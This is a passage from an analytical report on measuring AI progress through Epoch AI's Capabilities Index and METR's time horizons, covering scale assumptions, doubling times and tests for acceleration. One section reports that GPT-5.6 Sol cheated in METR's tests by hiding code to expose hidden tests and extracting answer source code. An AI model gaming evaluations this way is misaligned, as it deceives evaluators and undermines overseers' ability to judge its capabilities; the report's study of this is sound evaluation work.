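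Changes in the estimates for the two fixed models can cause larger revisions. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's raw capability by 0.06 and leave all other models unchanged. GPT-5 still scores 150, but each raw unit is now worth about 22 points instead of 24. o1 falls from 141.2 to 140.4, and a newer model with a raw capability of 3.2 falls from 163.1 to 160.9. The models furthest from the fixed pair move most, including the newest ones, which attract the most attention.

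The method can change too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation published a report on 4 November 2026 about moving the ECI to a Bayesian model. A Bayesian model combines the data with stated prior assumptions and gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. The earlier September intervals came from refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data.

The new version still uses the logistic formula, but it allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. It sets the zero point by making the difficulties sum to 0 and the unit by making the geometric mean of the slopes 1, then converts everything to the familiar scale. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, which excludes models that have only uninformative scores near the extremes. Anyone who keeps a copy of the ECI should record the method as well as the date, and should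 download the whole series again rather than add new values to old ones.

### What sets the spacing

A trend in points per year makes sense only if a point represents the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. A scale with equal units, such as degrees Celsius, is called an interval scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, which in theory makes a rise from 100 to 110 as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If a point represented a larger gain in capability at 150 than at 130, a straight line on the chart would hide an acceleration.

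The objection to this claim is that the spacing comes from the assumed curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for example, the logistic curve converts an improvement from 50% to 60% into 0.4 units of capability, and one from 85% to 95% into 1.2 units. If scores rose in a straight line with capability instead, both improvements would represent the same gain in capability.

Ho and colleagues also tried the straight line, cutting it off at 0% and 100%. They compared the two curves by cross-validation, fitting each to part of the data and using it to predict the rest. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.868 for the straight line and 0.864 for the logistic curve. The Akaike criterion, another measure of fit, slightly favoured the logistic curve. These results give little reason to prefer either curve, even though the two curves space the AI models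 differently.

There is also a purely mathematical version of the objection. Define a new capability K = e^C and a new difficulty E = e^D. The formula then becomes

score = K^a/(K^a + E^a).

The C and K formulas predict exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark result can show which scale is right. But a frontier that rises linearly by 0.55 units a year on the C scale grows exponentially on the K scale, by 73% a year. Any other relabelling that keeps the models and benchmarks in order would fit the results equally well if the curves were changed to match, so all these scales have only the order of the models in common.

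If the data clearly showed that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape on the C scale, differing only in position and steepness, that would be a good reason to choose the scale for the ECI. The present data don't show this clearly, because there are only 35 scores per benchmark on average and a straight line fits them about as well. A common shape would also show only that the scale was convenient for predicting benchmark scores. It would not establish whether equal steps on the scale are equal improvements in ability.

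The objection has less force for models with many scores between about 20% and 80%. The logistic curve is nearly straight in that range, so these models end up in similar positions whether the index uses a logistic curve or a straight line. Gaps that depend on scores near 0% or 100% are much more sensitive to the choice of curve. A researcher can check a claim about gaps by refitting the index with a different curve. If one gap is twice as large as another under the logistic curve but not under the straight line, the researcher should drop the claim about their ratio.

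*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises checking a benchmark's units before using it to judge progress. It also suggests tracking specific milestones and comparing samples of what the models produce. Another option is to convert the index back into expected benchmark scores, as Epoch AI does in a chart on its ECI page. For example, the expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI for a model with an ECI of 150 doesn't depend on how much capability a point represents elsewhere on the scale.

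### Elo ratings and the Rasch model

Chess ratings show what a better-defined unit looks like. In the Elo system, a player's chance of beating an opponent, if draws are ignored, is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)).

Elo ratings use the same logistic curve, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. As long as real games follow the formula, a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning whether the players are beginners or grandmasters, so a gap in points has the same meaning in terms of results anywhere on the scale.

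The closest equivalent in testing is the Rasch model, which is Ho and colleagues' formula with the slope held equal across benchmarks. If that slope is 1, one extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7, on every benchmark. The ECI's slopes differ, so the effect of the same gain depends on the benchmark. Ten extra points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI.

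A researcher could keep only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and fit a Rasch model to them. This would discard much of the data, and the result would still measure success on benchmark questions, which isn't quite the ability people want to know about. The difference hardly matters in chess, where being good mostly means winning games. But a model that doubles its odds of solving competition problems hasn't necessarily become twice as good at mathematics.

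The opposite approach drops the assumed curve and requires only that more capable models score higher. That assumption is much easier to defend, but it produces a ranking without distances, which can't be used to measure how fast AI is improving. The ECI is a compromise between the two. It can use benchmarks with very different slopes and still give distances, but those distances partly depend on an assumption that can barely be tested with the data.

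### The evidence from METR's time horizons

The best evidence for the ECI is that it can predict results that did not go into it. METR's time horizons are a useful test because METR's task suite isn't among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues took a random 60% of the models that had both a capability estimate and a time horizon, and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. They then used the line to predict the horizons of the other 40%, with an R² of 0.85.

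Single benchmarks usually did worse. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for the comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means that guessing the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but this was based on only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

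This is good evidence that the index captures something beyond the particular benchmarks it contains. A scale made of noise, or of skills that mattered only on those 38 tests, could not have predicted METR's results so well. The fit also supports Epoch AI's rule of thumb for converting between the two measures. The fitted line is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

so the horizon doubles with every ln 2/3.69, or 0.19, units of capability. That is about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points that Epoch AI gives.

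An R² of 0.85 still allows large errors in individual predictions. If the horizons in the sample typically differ from their average by a factor of 4, the predictions would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. A predicted horizon of two hours could then easily turn out to be 70 minutes or nearly three and a half hours.

The test is also easier than it looks. Newer models have both higher capability estimates and longer horizons, so almost anything that increased steadily over the same period, including the release date, would predict horizons fairly well. The random split makes the test easier still, because it puts old and new models in both groups. It would be more informative to predict differences in horizon between models released in the same few months, or to fit the line to older models and predict the horizons of later ones.

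The result doesn't settle the dispute about spacing either, because the fit can be used to convert one scale into the other but not to tell which has equal steps. Ho and colleagues compared capability with the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon itself grows exponentially with capability. Someone can accept the 0.85 and still believe either that ability is proportional to hours, in which case the ECI greatly compresses recent progress, or that the ECI is the better scale, in which case hours exaggerate it.

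Epoch AI says that the ECI is linear in theory, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. If so, a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't imply steady growth in economic value or in the potential for harm.

### More than one kind of ability

The formula gives each model a single capability number, which assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but defend it as a simplification that works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. Models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others, so one number captures much of the difference between them.

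However, the errors vary consistently by developer and type of task, which random noise wouldn't cause. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher.

Ho and colleagues also describe how Greg Burnham of Epoch AI applied principal components analysis, a technique for finding the few dimensions that explain most of the variation in a table of scores, to nearly the same data. The first dimension roughly matched general capability. He called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Two models with the same general capability can therefore be quite different to use.

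Epoch AI now calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, a post by a statistician who worked on them, reports that Claude models consistently do better at software engineering than other models with similar general scores. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. The method aligns the level of each separate index with that of the general one, so the indices can show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

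Adding people to the scale creates another problem. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty value can be right for both. It proposes extending the index to give each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

Changes in an index's mix of benchmarks can distort a time series. Suppose a model would score 160 on coding alone and 150 on mathematics alone. An index that weighted the two equally would give it 155, and one that gave coding three times as much weight would give it 157.5. If researchers added many coding benchmarks in the year that developers concentrated on coding, the index would rise faster than one with a fixed mix. This may explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024, when new reasoning benchmarks and new reasoning models arrived at about the same time.

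Decisions about what counts as one benchmark affect these weights, although nobody at Epoch AI sets them by hand. Standard item response theory uses the result on every question, but Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They note that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty therefore roughly doubles its influence, even though the models have answered the same questions.

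Developers can also affect the mix by training for well-known tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that major developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks those developers had not reported. They used only benchmarks created since 2024, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced similar gaps, so the test didn't establish that developers had gained from such training. With only 19 benchmarks, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

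## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR measures its time horizon in the working time of a skilled person, a unit that has meaning outside the test. This makes the time horizon easier to explain than a point on the ECI, but the series can be no more accurate than METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people.

### Timing people and testing models

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, combines three collections of tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the tasks, and a March analysis by METR (2026) gives the counts.

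| Collection | Content | Tasks | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Small tasks that involve operating software | 66 | 1 |
| HCAST | Harder software engineering, including machine learning | 157 | 28 |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research engineering | 5 | 5 |

The shortest task takes a human one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, which limits the influence of any one kind of problem.

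METR first times people doing the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length.

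Most of the long tasks have only estimates of how long they take humans. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In its previous suite, it had measured them for 6 of 14.

The people METR timed were also new to the project, unlike most professionals at work. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR timed very few people, a biased sample drawn from its own peers.

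The second step is to run each model on the same tasks, usually six to eight times per task. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a failure and checks the runs for cheating.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

The third step is to fit a curve to the results. METR assumes that success depends on the logarithm of task length:

success rate = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here, t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the same logistic curve that the ECI uses, except that task difficulty comes from human working time instead of AI results, and each model has its own slope, whereas the ECI gives each benchmark one. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely.

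For an invented model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success | 78% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The last step is to read off the task lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%. The 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β),

which is about 12 minutes for this model, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Real gaps can be even larger. In METR's March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

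The model in the table fails 30% of half-hour tasks and passes 30% of eight-hour ones, so Epoch AI's page is speaking loosely when it describes the horizon as the longest task that a model can complete. The 50% success rate is also an average, and success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR, which then estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, found that the model always passed about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who uses the model for one kind of work may therefore find it much more or much less reliable than the horizon suggests.

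### A doubling time from two models

METR's table from January 2026 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes, with a 95% interval from 32 to 106. Claude Opus 4.5 has 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Anthropic released the first model on 24 February 2025 and the second on 24 November 2025, which is 273 days later. The horizon grew by a factor of 320/60, or 5.3, so

number of doublings = log₂(320/60) = 2.42,

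doubling time = 273/2.42 = 113 days.

Taking opposite ends of the two intervals gives a crude range for the doubling time. If the horizon went from 32 to 729 minutes, it doubled about every 60 days. If it went from 106 to 170 minutes, it doubled about every 400 days. Either case would require both estimates to be far off, in opposite directions. Treating the errors as independent and roughly normal on the logarithmic scale gives a range of about 70 to 260 days. Even that is probably too wide, because METR ran both models on mostly the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI models, both horizons would be higher but the ratio between them would be much the same.

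This uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* reports that METR's original data had only 14 tasks that take people one to four hours, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025. A 50% pass rate on 14 tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Running a model more often on the same tasks doesn't reduce this error much if the model passes some every time and fails others every time. In January 2026, one of the method's main developers wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026).

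### Why published doubling times differ

METR has published several doubling times for the 50% horizon. All of them describe real calculations, but they imply very different amounts of growth.

| Data | Models released since | Doubling time in days (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | 2019 | 207 | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
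| Time Horizon 1.0 | 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2023 | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 2024 | 109 | 10-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 2024 | 89 | 17-fold |

The start date affects the estimated doubling time most. With the old suite alone, the doubling time falls from 196 to 109 days when the series starts in 2024 instead of 2019. The trend may have changed in 2024, or the join between short and long task families could have produced the bend.

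The often-quoted doubling time of about four months is also measured from a late start date. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to four months in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributed the four months to the original plot without giving a date range, which makes the long-run trend look much faster than METR had reported.

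The measured doubling time also depends on the task suite. Moving from version 1.0 to 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while the one for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. A line through just those two models has a doubling time of 172 days with the old values and 151 days with the new ones.

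METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval. This is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it seems, because the interval reflects how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

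METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. Two of five models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks. On the new suite, three models had nearly the same horizons with either tool, so the change of tasks explains more of the shift than the change of software.

METR also re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, and none from before 2023. Its series since 2019 therefore combines old-suite values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new-suite values wherever it has them. The doubling time of this mixed series is still 196 days, but we can't tell from that how the three oldest models would have done on the new tasks.

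The third influence is the success rate. If every model has the same slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and both double equally fast. METR says the two trends have been very similar, but they can differ when the slope changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for an example. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. We can draw METR's curve through these two groups by placing them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

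| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | about 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The 80% values are rough, because they lie far below the shortest tasks used in the calculation. But they show how two people could draw opposite conclusions about the pace of progress from the same results. One doubling time describes how quickly agents start to manage longer tasks some of the time, and the other describes how quickly they become reliable on short ones.

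### Errors in the human times

If METR's task lengths were all 30% too long, its horizons would all be 30% too long. The doubling time wouldn't change, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart without tilting it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found this pattern when recalculating METR's results, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

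We don't know which way the horizons should be corrected. METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. But METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raised horizons by 28–47%. These corrections might partly cancel out, but nobody has shown this.

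An error that grows with task length distorts the trend more. If METR's strongest people worked on its hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

The time a task takes people may also be an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to linear. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

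The frontier crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, at 60 minutes. A doubling time that covers those two years therefore includes some doublings that required little improvement in capability. The 113-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 avoids this problem because both horizons are above 30 minutes.

### The slope and the March 2026 correction

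On 3 March 2026, METR corrected the slope of its curves. Its procedure had penalised steep curves, a form of regularisation, which statisticians use to stop a statistical model from following random noise too closely. The penalty had made all the curves too shallow.

A curve that is too shallow overestimates a strong model's horizon. Most of the tasks are short enough for such a model to do well on, so its horizon has to be extrapolated from those results to the task length at which success would fall to 50%. Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is about 7 hours with a slope of 0.7 and about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had fallen by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had stayed the same, the doubling time in the earlier example would have risen from 113 to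 130 days.

Failures on very easy tasks can have the same effect. METR tried replacing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with passes. This made the model's results strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, as one would expect, to more than two hours.

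METR also tried other reasonable curves. For recent models, these curves lowered the estimated 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A version that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. That is a good argument for using a common slope, although most of the alternative estimates fell within METR's wide confidence intervals.

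### The horizon as an exponential of the raw score

*How to game the METR plot* suggests that the horizon may add little information to a model's plain accuracy on the benchmark. Some arithmetic shows why. Imagine a suite whose tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of length, from one minute to 16 hours (960 minutes), so that there are as many tasks between one and two hours as between four and eight. A model that passes every task shorter than h minutes and fails all longer ones gets the score

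s = ln h/ln 960, and therefore h = 960^s.

The horizon grows exponentially with the score, roughly doubling with every 10 extra points. Real models don't have such a sharp limit. The last column below gives the average score on the same suite if success declines gradually, with a slope of 0.6.

| 50% horizon | Score with a sharp limit | Score with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 50% |
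| 1 hour | 60% | 57% |
| 2 hours | 70% | 65% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 90% | 78% |
| 16 hours | 100% | 84% |

In the middle of the range, the horizon doubles with each gain of about 7 points in score. If models gained 7 points every four months, their scores would form a straight line on an ordinary chart, while the horizon would double every four months.

This doesn't make METR's exponential trend an artefact, because the method doesn't force scores to rise steadily. If each gain of 7 points had taken developers longer than the last, the doubling time would have lengthened. Converting scores to hours is also useful, because a score of 65% means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. But the argument does show that steady gains in score are enough to produce a dramatic curve on a chart in hours.

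The table also shows why horizons become unstable near the end of a suite. Raising the horizon from 8 to 16 hours takes only about 5 points, compared with nearly 8 points from 30 minutes to one hour, so one lucky success changes a strong model's horizon more than a weaker model's.

### The ceiling near 16 hours

To locate the 50% point well, METR needs tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could barely set an upper limit. The estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

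A handful of tasks had a large effect on that estimate. Using only the private tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removes the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Those tasks require a model to optimise something, which Claude Opus 4.6 does particularly well, so the gap may reflect a real strength that the small suite overweights.

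On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. A time series should record any result in that range as a lower bound of 16 hours. Plotting it as exactly 16 hours would make growth appear to slow at the point where the suite ran out of hard tasks, and leaving it out would remove one of the strongest models.

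### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. The model sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another case it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

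| Cheating attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. The standard rule gives too low a value if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

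METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is reasonable for assessing the risk of a release, but the judgement can't serve as evidence that the trend continued, because METR assumed that it did when making the judgement.

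### Longer and less tidy tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an expanded suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

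The longer tasks should help raise the ceiling on what the suite can measure, and the open-ended ones address the complaint that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Most tasks in version 1.1 are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The expanded suite again changes what the series measures, so its results need their own column until METR has tested enough of the same models on both suites.

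Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work are far shorter than the METR chart implies. Using company data, he estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as long.

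Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths are based on people new to a project, while Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of roughly three and four times. Naam also compares the companies' figures with horizons extrapolated from another index, not with METR measurements of the same models, so some of the remaining gap may come from the conversion. Testing the same agents on METR's suite and on a sample of real projects, and timing the same people on both, would separate these explanations.

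## Testing whether AI progress has sped up

METR's time horizon has doubled more than twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019, and the ECI rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Random scatter or a change in the tests can produce a bend like this. A flexible enough curve will fit any bend, real or accidental, so a more informative test is whether a curve with a bend predicts later results better than a straight line does.

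### Scoring curves on later data

To compare curves fairly, the researcher first writes down the candidates, then fits each one to the early part of the series and measures how far its predictions miss the later part. Finally, the researcher repeats the comparison, leaving out one observation at a time, and checks whether the same curve still predicts best.

Expanding-window cross-validation repeats the comparison as the early part grows. Suppose six models, released at equal intervals, score 100, 105, 109, 116, 122 and 131 on some index. We compare a straight line, which represents progress at a constant pace, with a quadratic curve, which allows the pace to change at a constant rate. We fit both to the first three scores to predict the fourth, then to the first four to predict the fifth, and finally to the first five to predict the sixth.

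| Fitted to | Actual next score | Line predicts | Quadratic predicts | Line's error | Quadratic's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 scores | 116 | 113.7 | 112.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| First 4 scores | 122 | 120.5 | 123.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| First 5 scores | 131 | 126.9 | 129.4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |

The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is 2.9 for the line and 2.6 for the quadratic, so the quadratic predicted the unseen scores slightly better. A straight line is a quadratic with no curvature, so if we had fitted both curves to all six scores, the quadratic would have fit at least as well as the line. When the curves have to predict unseen scores, the line can have the smaller error.

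All the evidence for acceleration in this series comes from its last model. Without that model, the line's error falls to 2.0 and the quadratic's rises to 2.9, so the line does better.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran this kind of comparison on four measures of capability. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability, built from results on individual questions in several math benchmarks. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools.

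One of the eight curves treats reasoning models separately. Developers train these models to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Steady progress |
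| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a new pace when reasoning models arrive |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a breakpoint between them | A new pace from some date, if the data justify the extra complexity |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
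| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth in proportion to what has already accumulated |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at date t₀ |

The first training period ended in June 2024 for the ECI and in January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI calculated the prediction error for the next observation alone and for all observations within three, six, nine and 12 months. It prepared each dataset in four ways, then scored two of those versions by two methods and the other two by one. These choices give 30 possible rankings of the curves for each measure, so choosing the six-month error in advance mattered.

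Epoch AI also repeated each ranking after leaving out single observations or, for the daily series, blocks of 10% of the data. If another curve beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI included both in the group of best curves. It describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal statistical test.

The reasoning split did best overall for the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

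Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on each of the three measures, so the study couldn't establish an exact growth rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point about the time horizons. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, because the reasoning split implies that the pace changed once and then stayed constant, while the exponential and the hyperbola imply that it keeps rising.

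Newer data fit a single change in pace better than a continuing acceleration. In figures Epoch AI published in September 2026, the best ECI score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150 for GPT-5 in 329 days, then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in another 306 days. Both rises work out at about 15 points a year. If the pace had still been increasing, the second rise should have been faster.

The comparison favors the reasoning split in one respect. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data only, but it chose the curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. Someone forecasting in June 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a second line to.

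The three measures that agree aren't independent either. The mathematics index and the ECI both include the benchmarks FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. All three measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models directly on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

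### False alarms

Ho and colleagues measured how often a detection program reports an acceleration that didn't happen. They simulated histories of AI progress with a known pace, generated benchmark scores from them, and gave the program only the scores. The program estimated each model's capability, then fitted a two-part line to the frontier models, choosing where to put the break. It reported an acceleration if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

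With a moderate amount of noise, the program detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

On average, the program reported an acceleration in 38% of histories that had none. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed.

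Such a high rate is less surprising if we consider how little data a recent break leaves. Suppose two frontier models come out three months apart, and the error in each capability estimate is typically 0.05 units, a value that Ho and colleagues give as an example. The standard error of the slope between them is

√2 × 0.05/0.25 = 0.28 units per year.

The true pace in the simulations was about 0.55 units a year, so the measured pace could easily be 50% too high. The program also tries many possible breakpoints, which gives it many chances to find a steep stretch.

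Ho and colleagues then ran the program on real models. It placed a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after, or about 8 and 16 points a year on the ECI's scale. The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for reporting an acceleration. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7.

The chance that the 2024 speed-up is a false alarm depends on the program's 38% false-alarm rate, how plausible a speed-up was beforehand, and how often the program detects real ones, so it can differ from 38%. If we assume that the program detects 90% of real speed-ups, an alarm changes the probability of a real speed-up as follows.

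| Probability before the alarm | After, with 14% false alarms | After, with 38% | After, with 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 96% | 90% | 87% |

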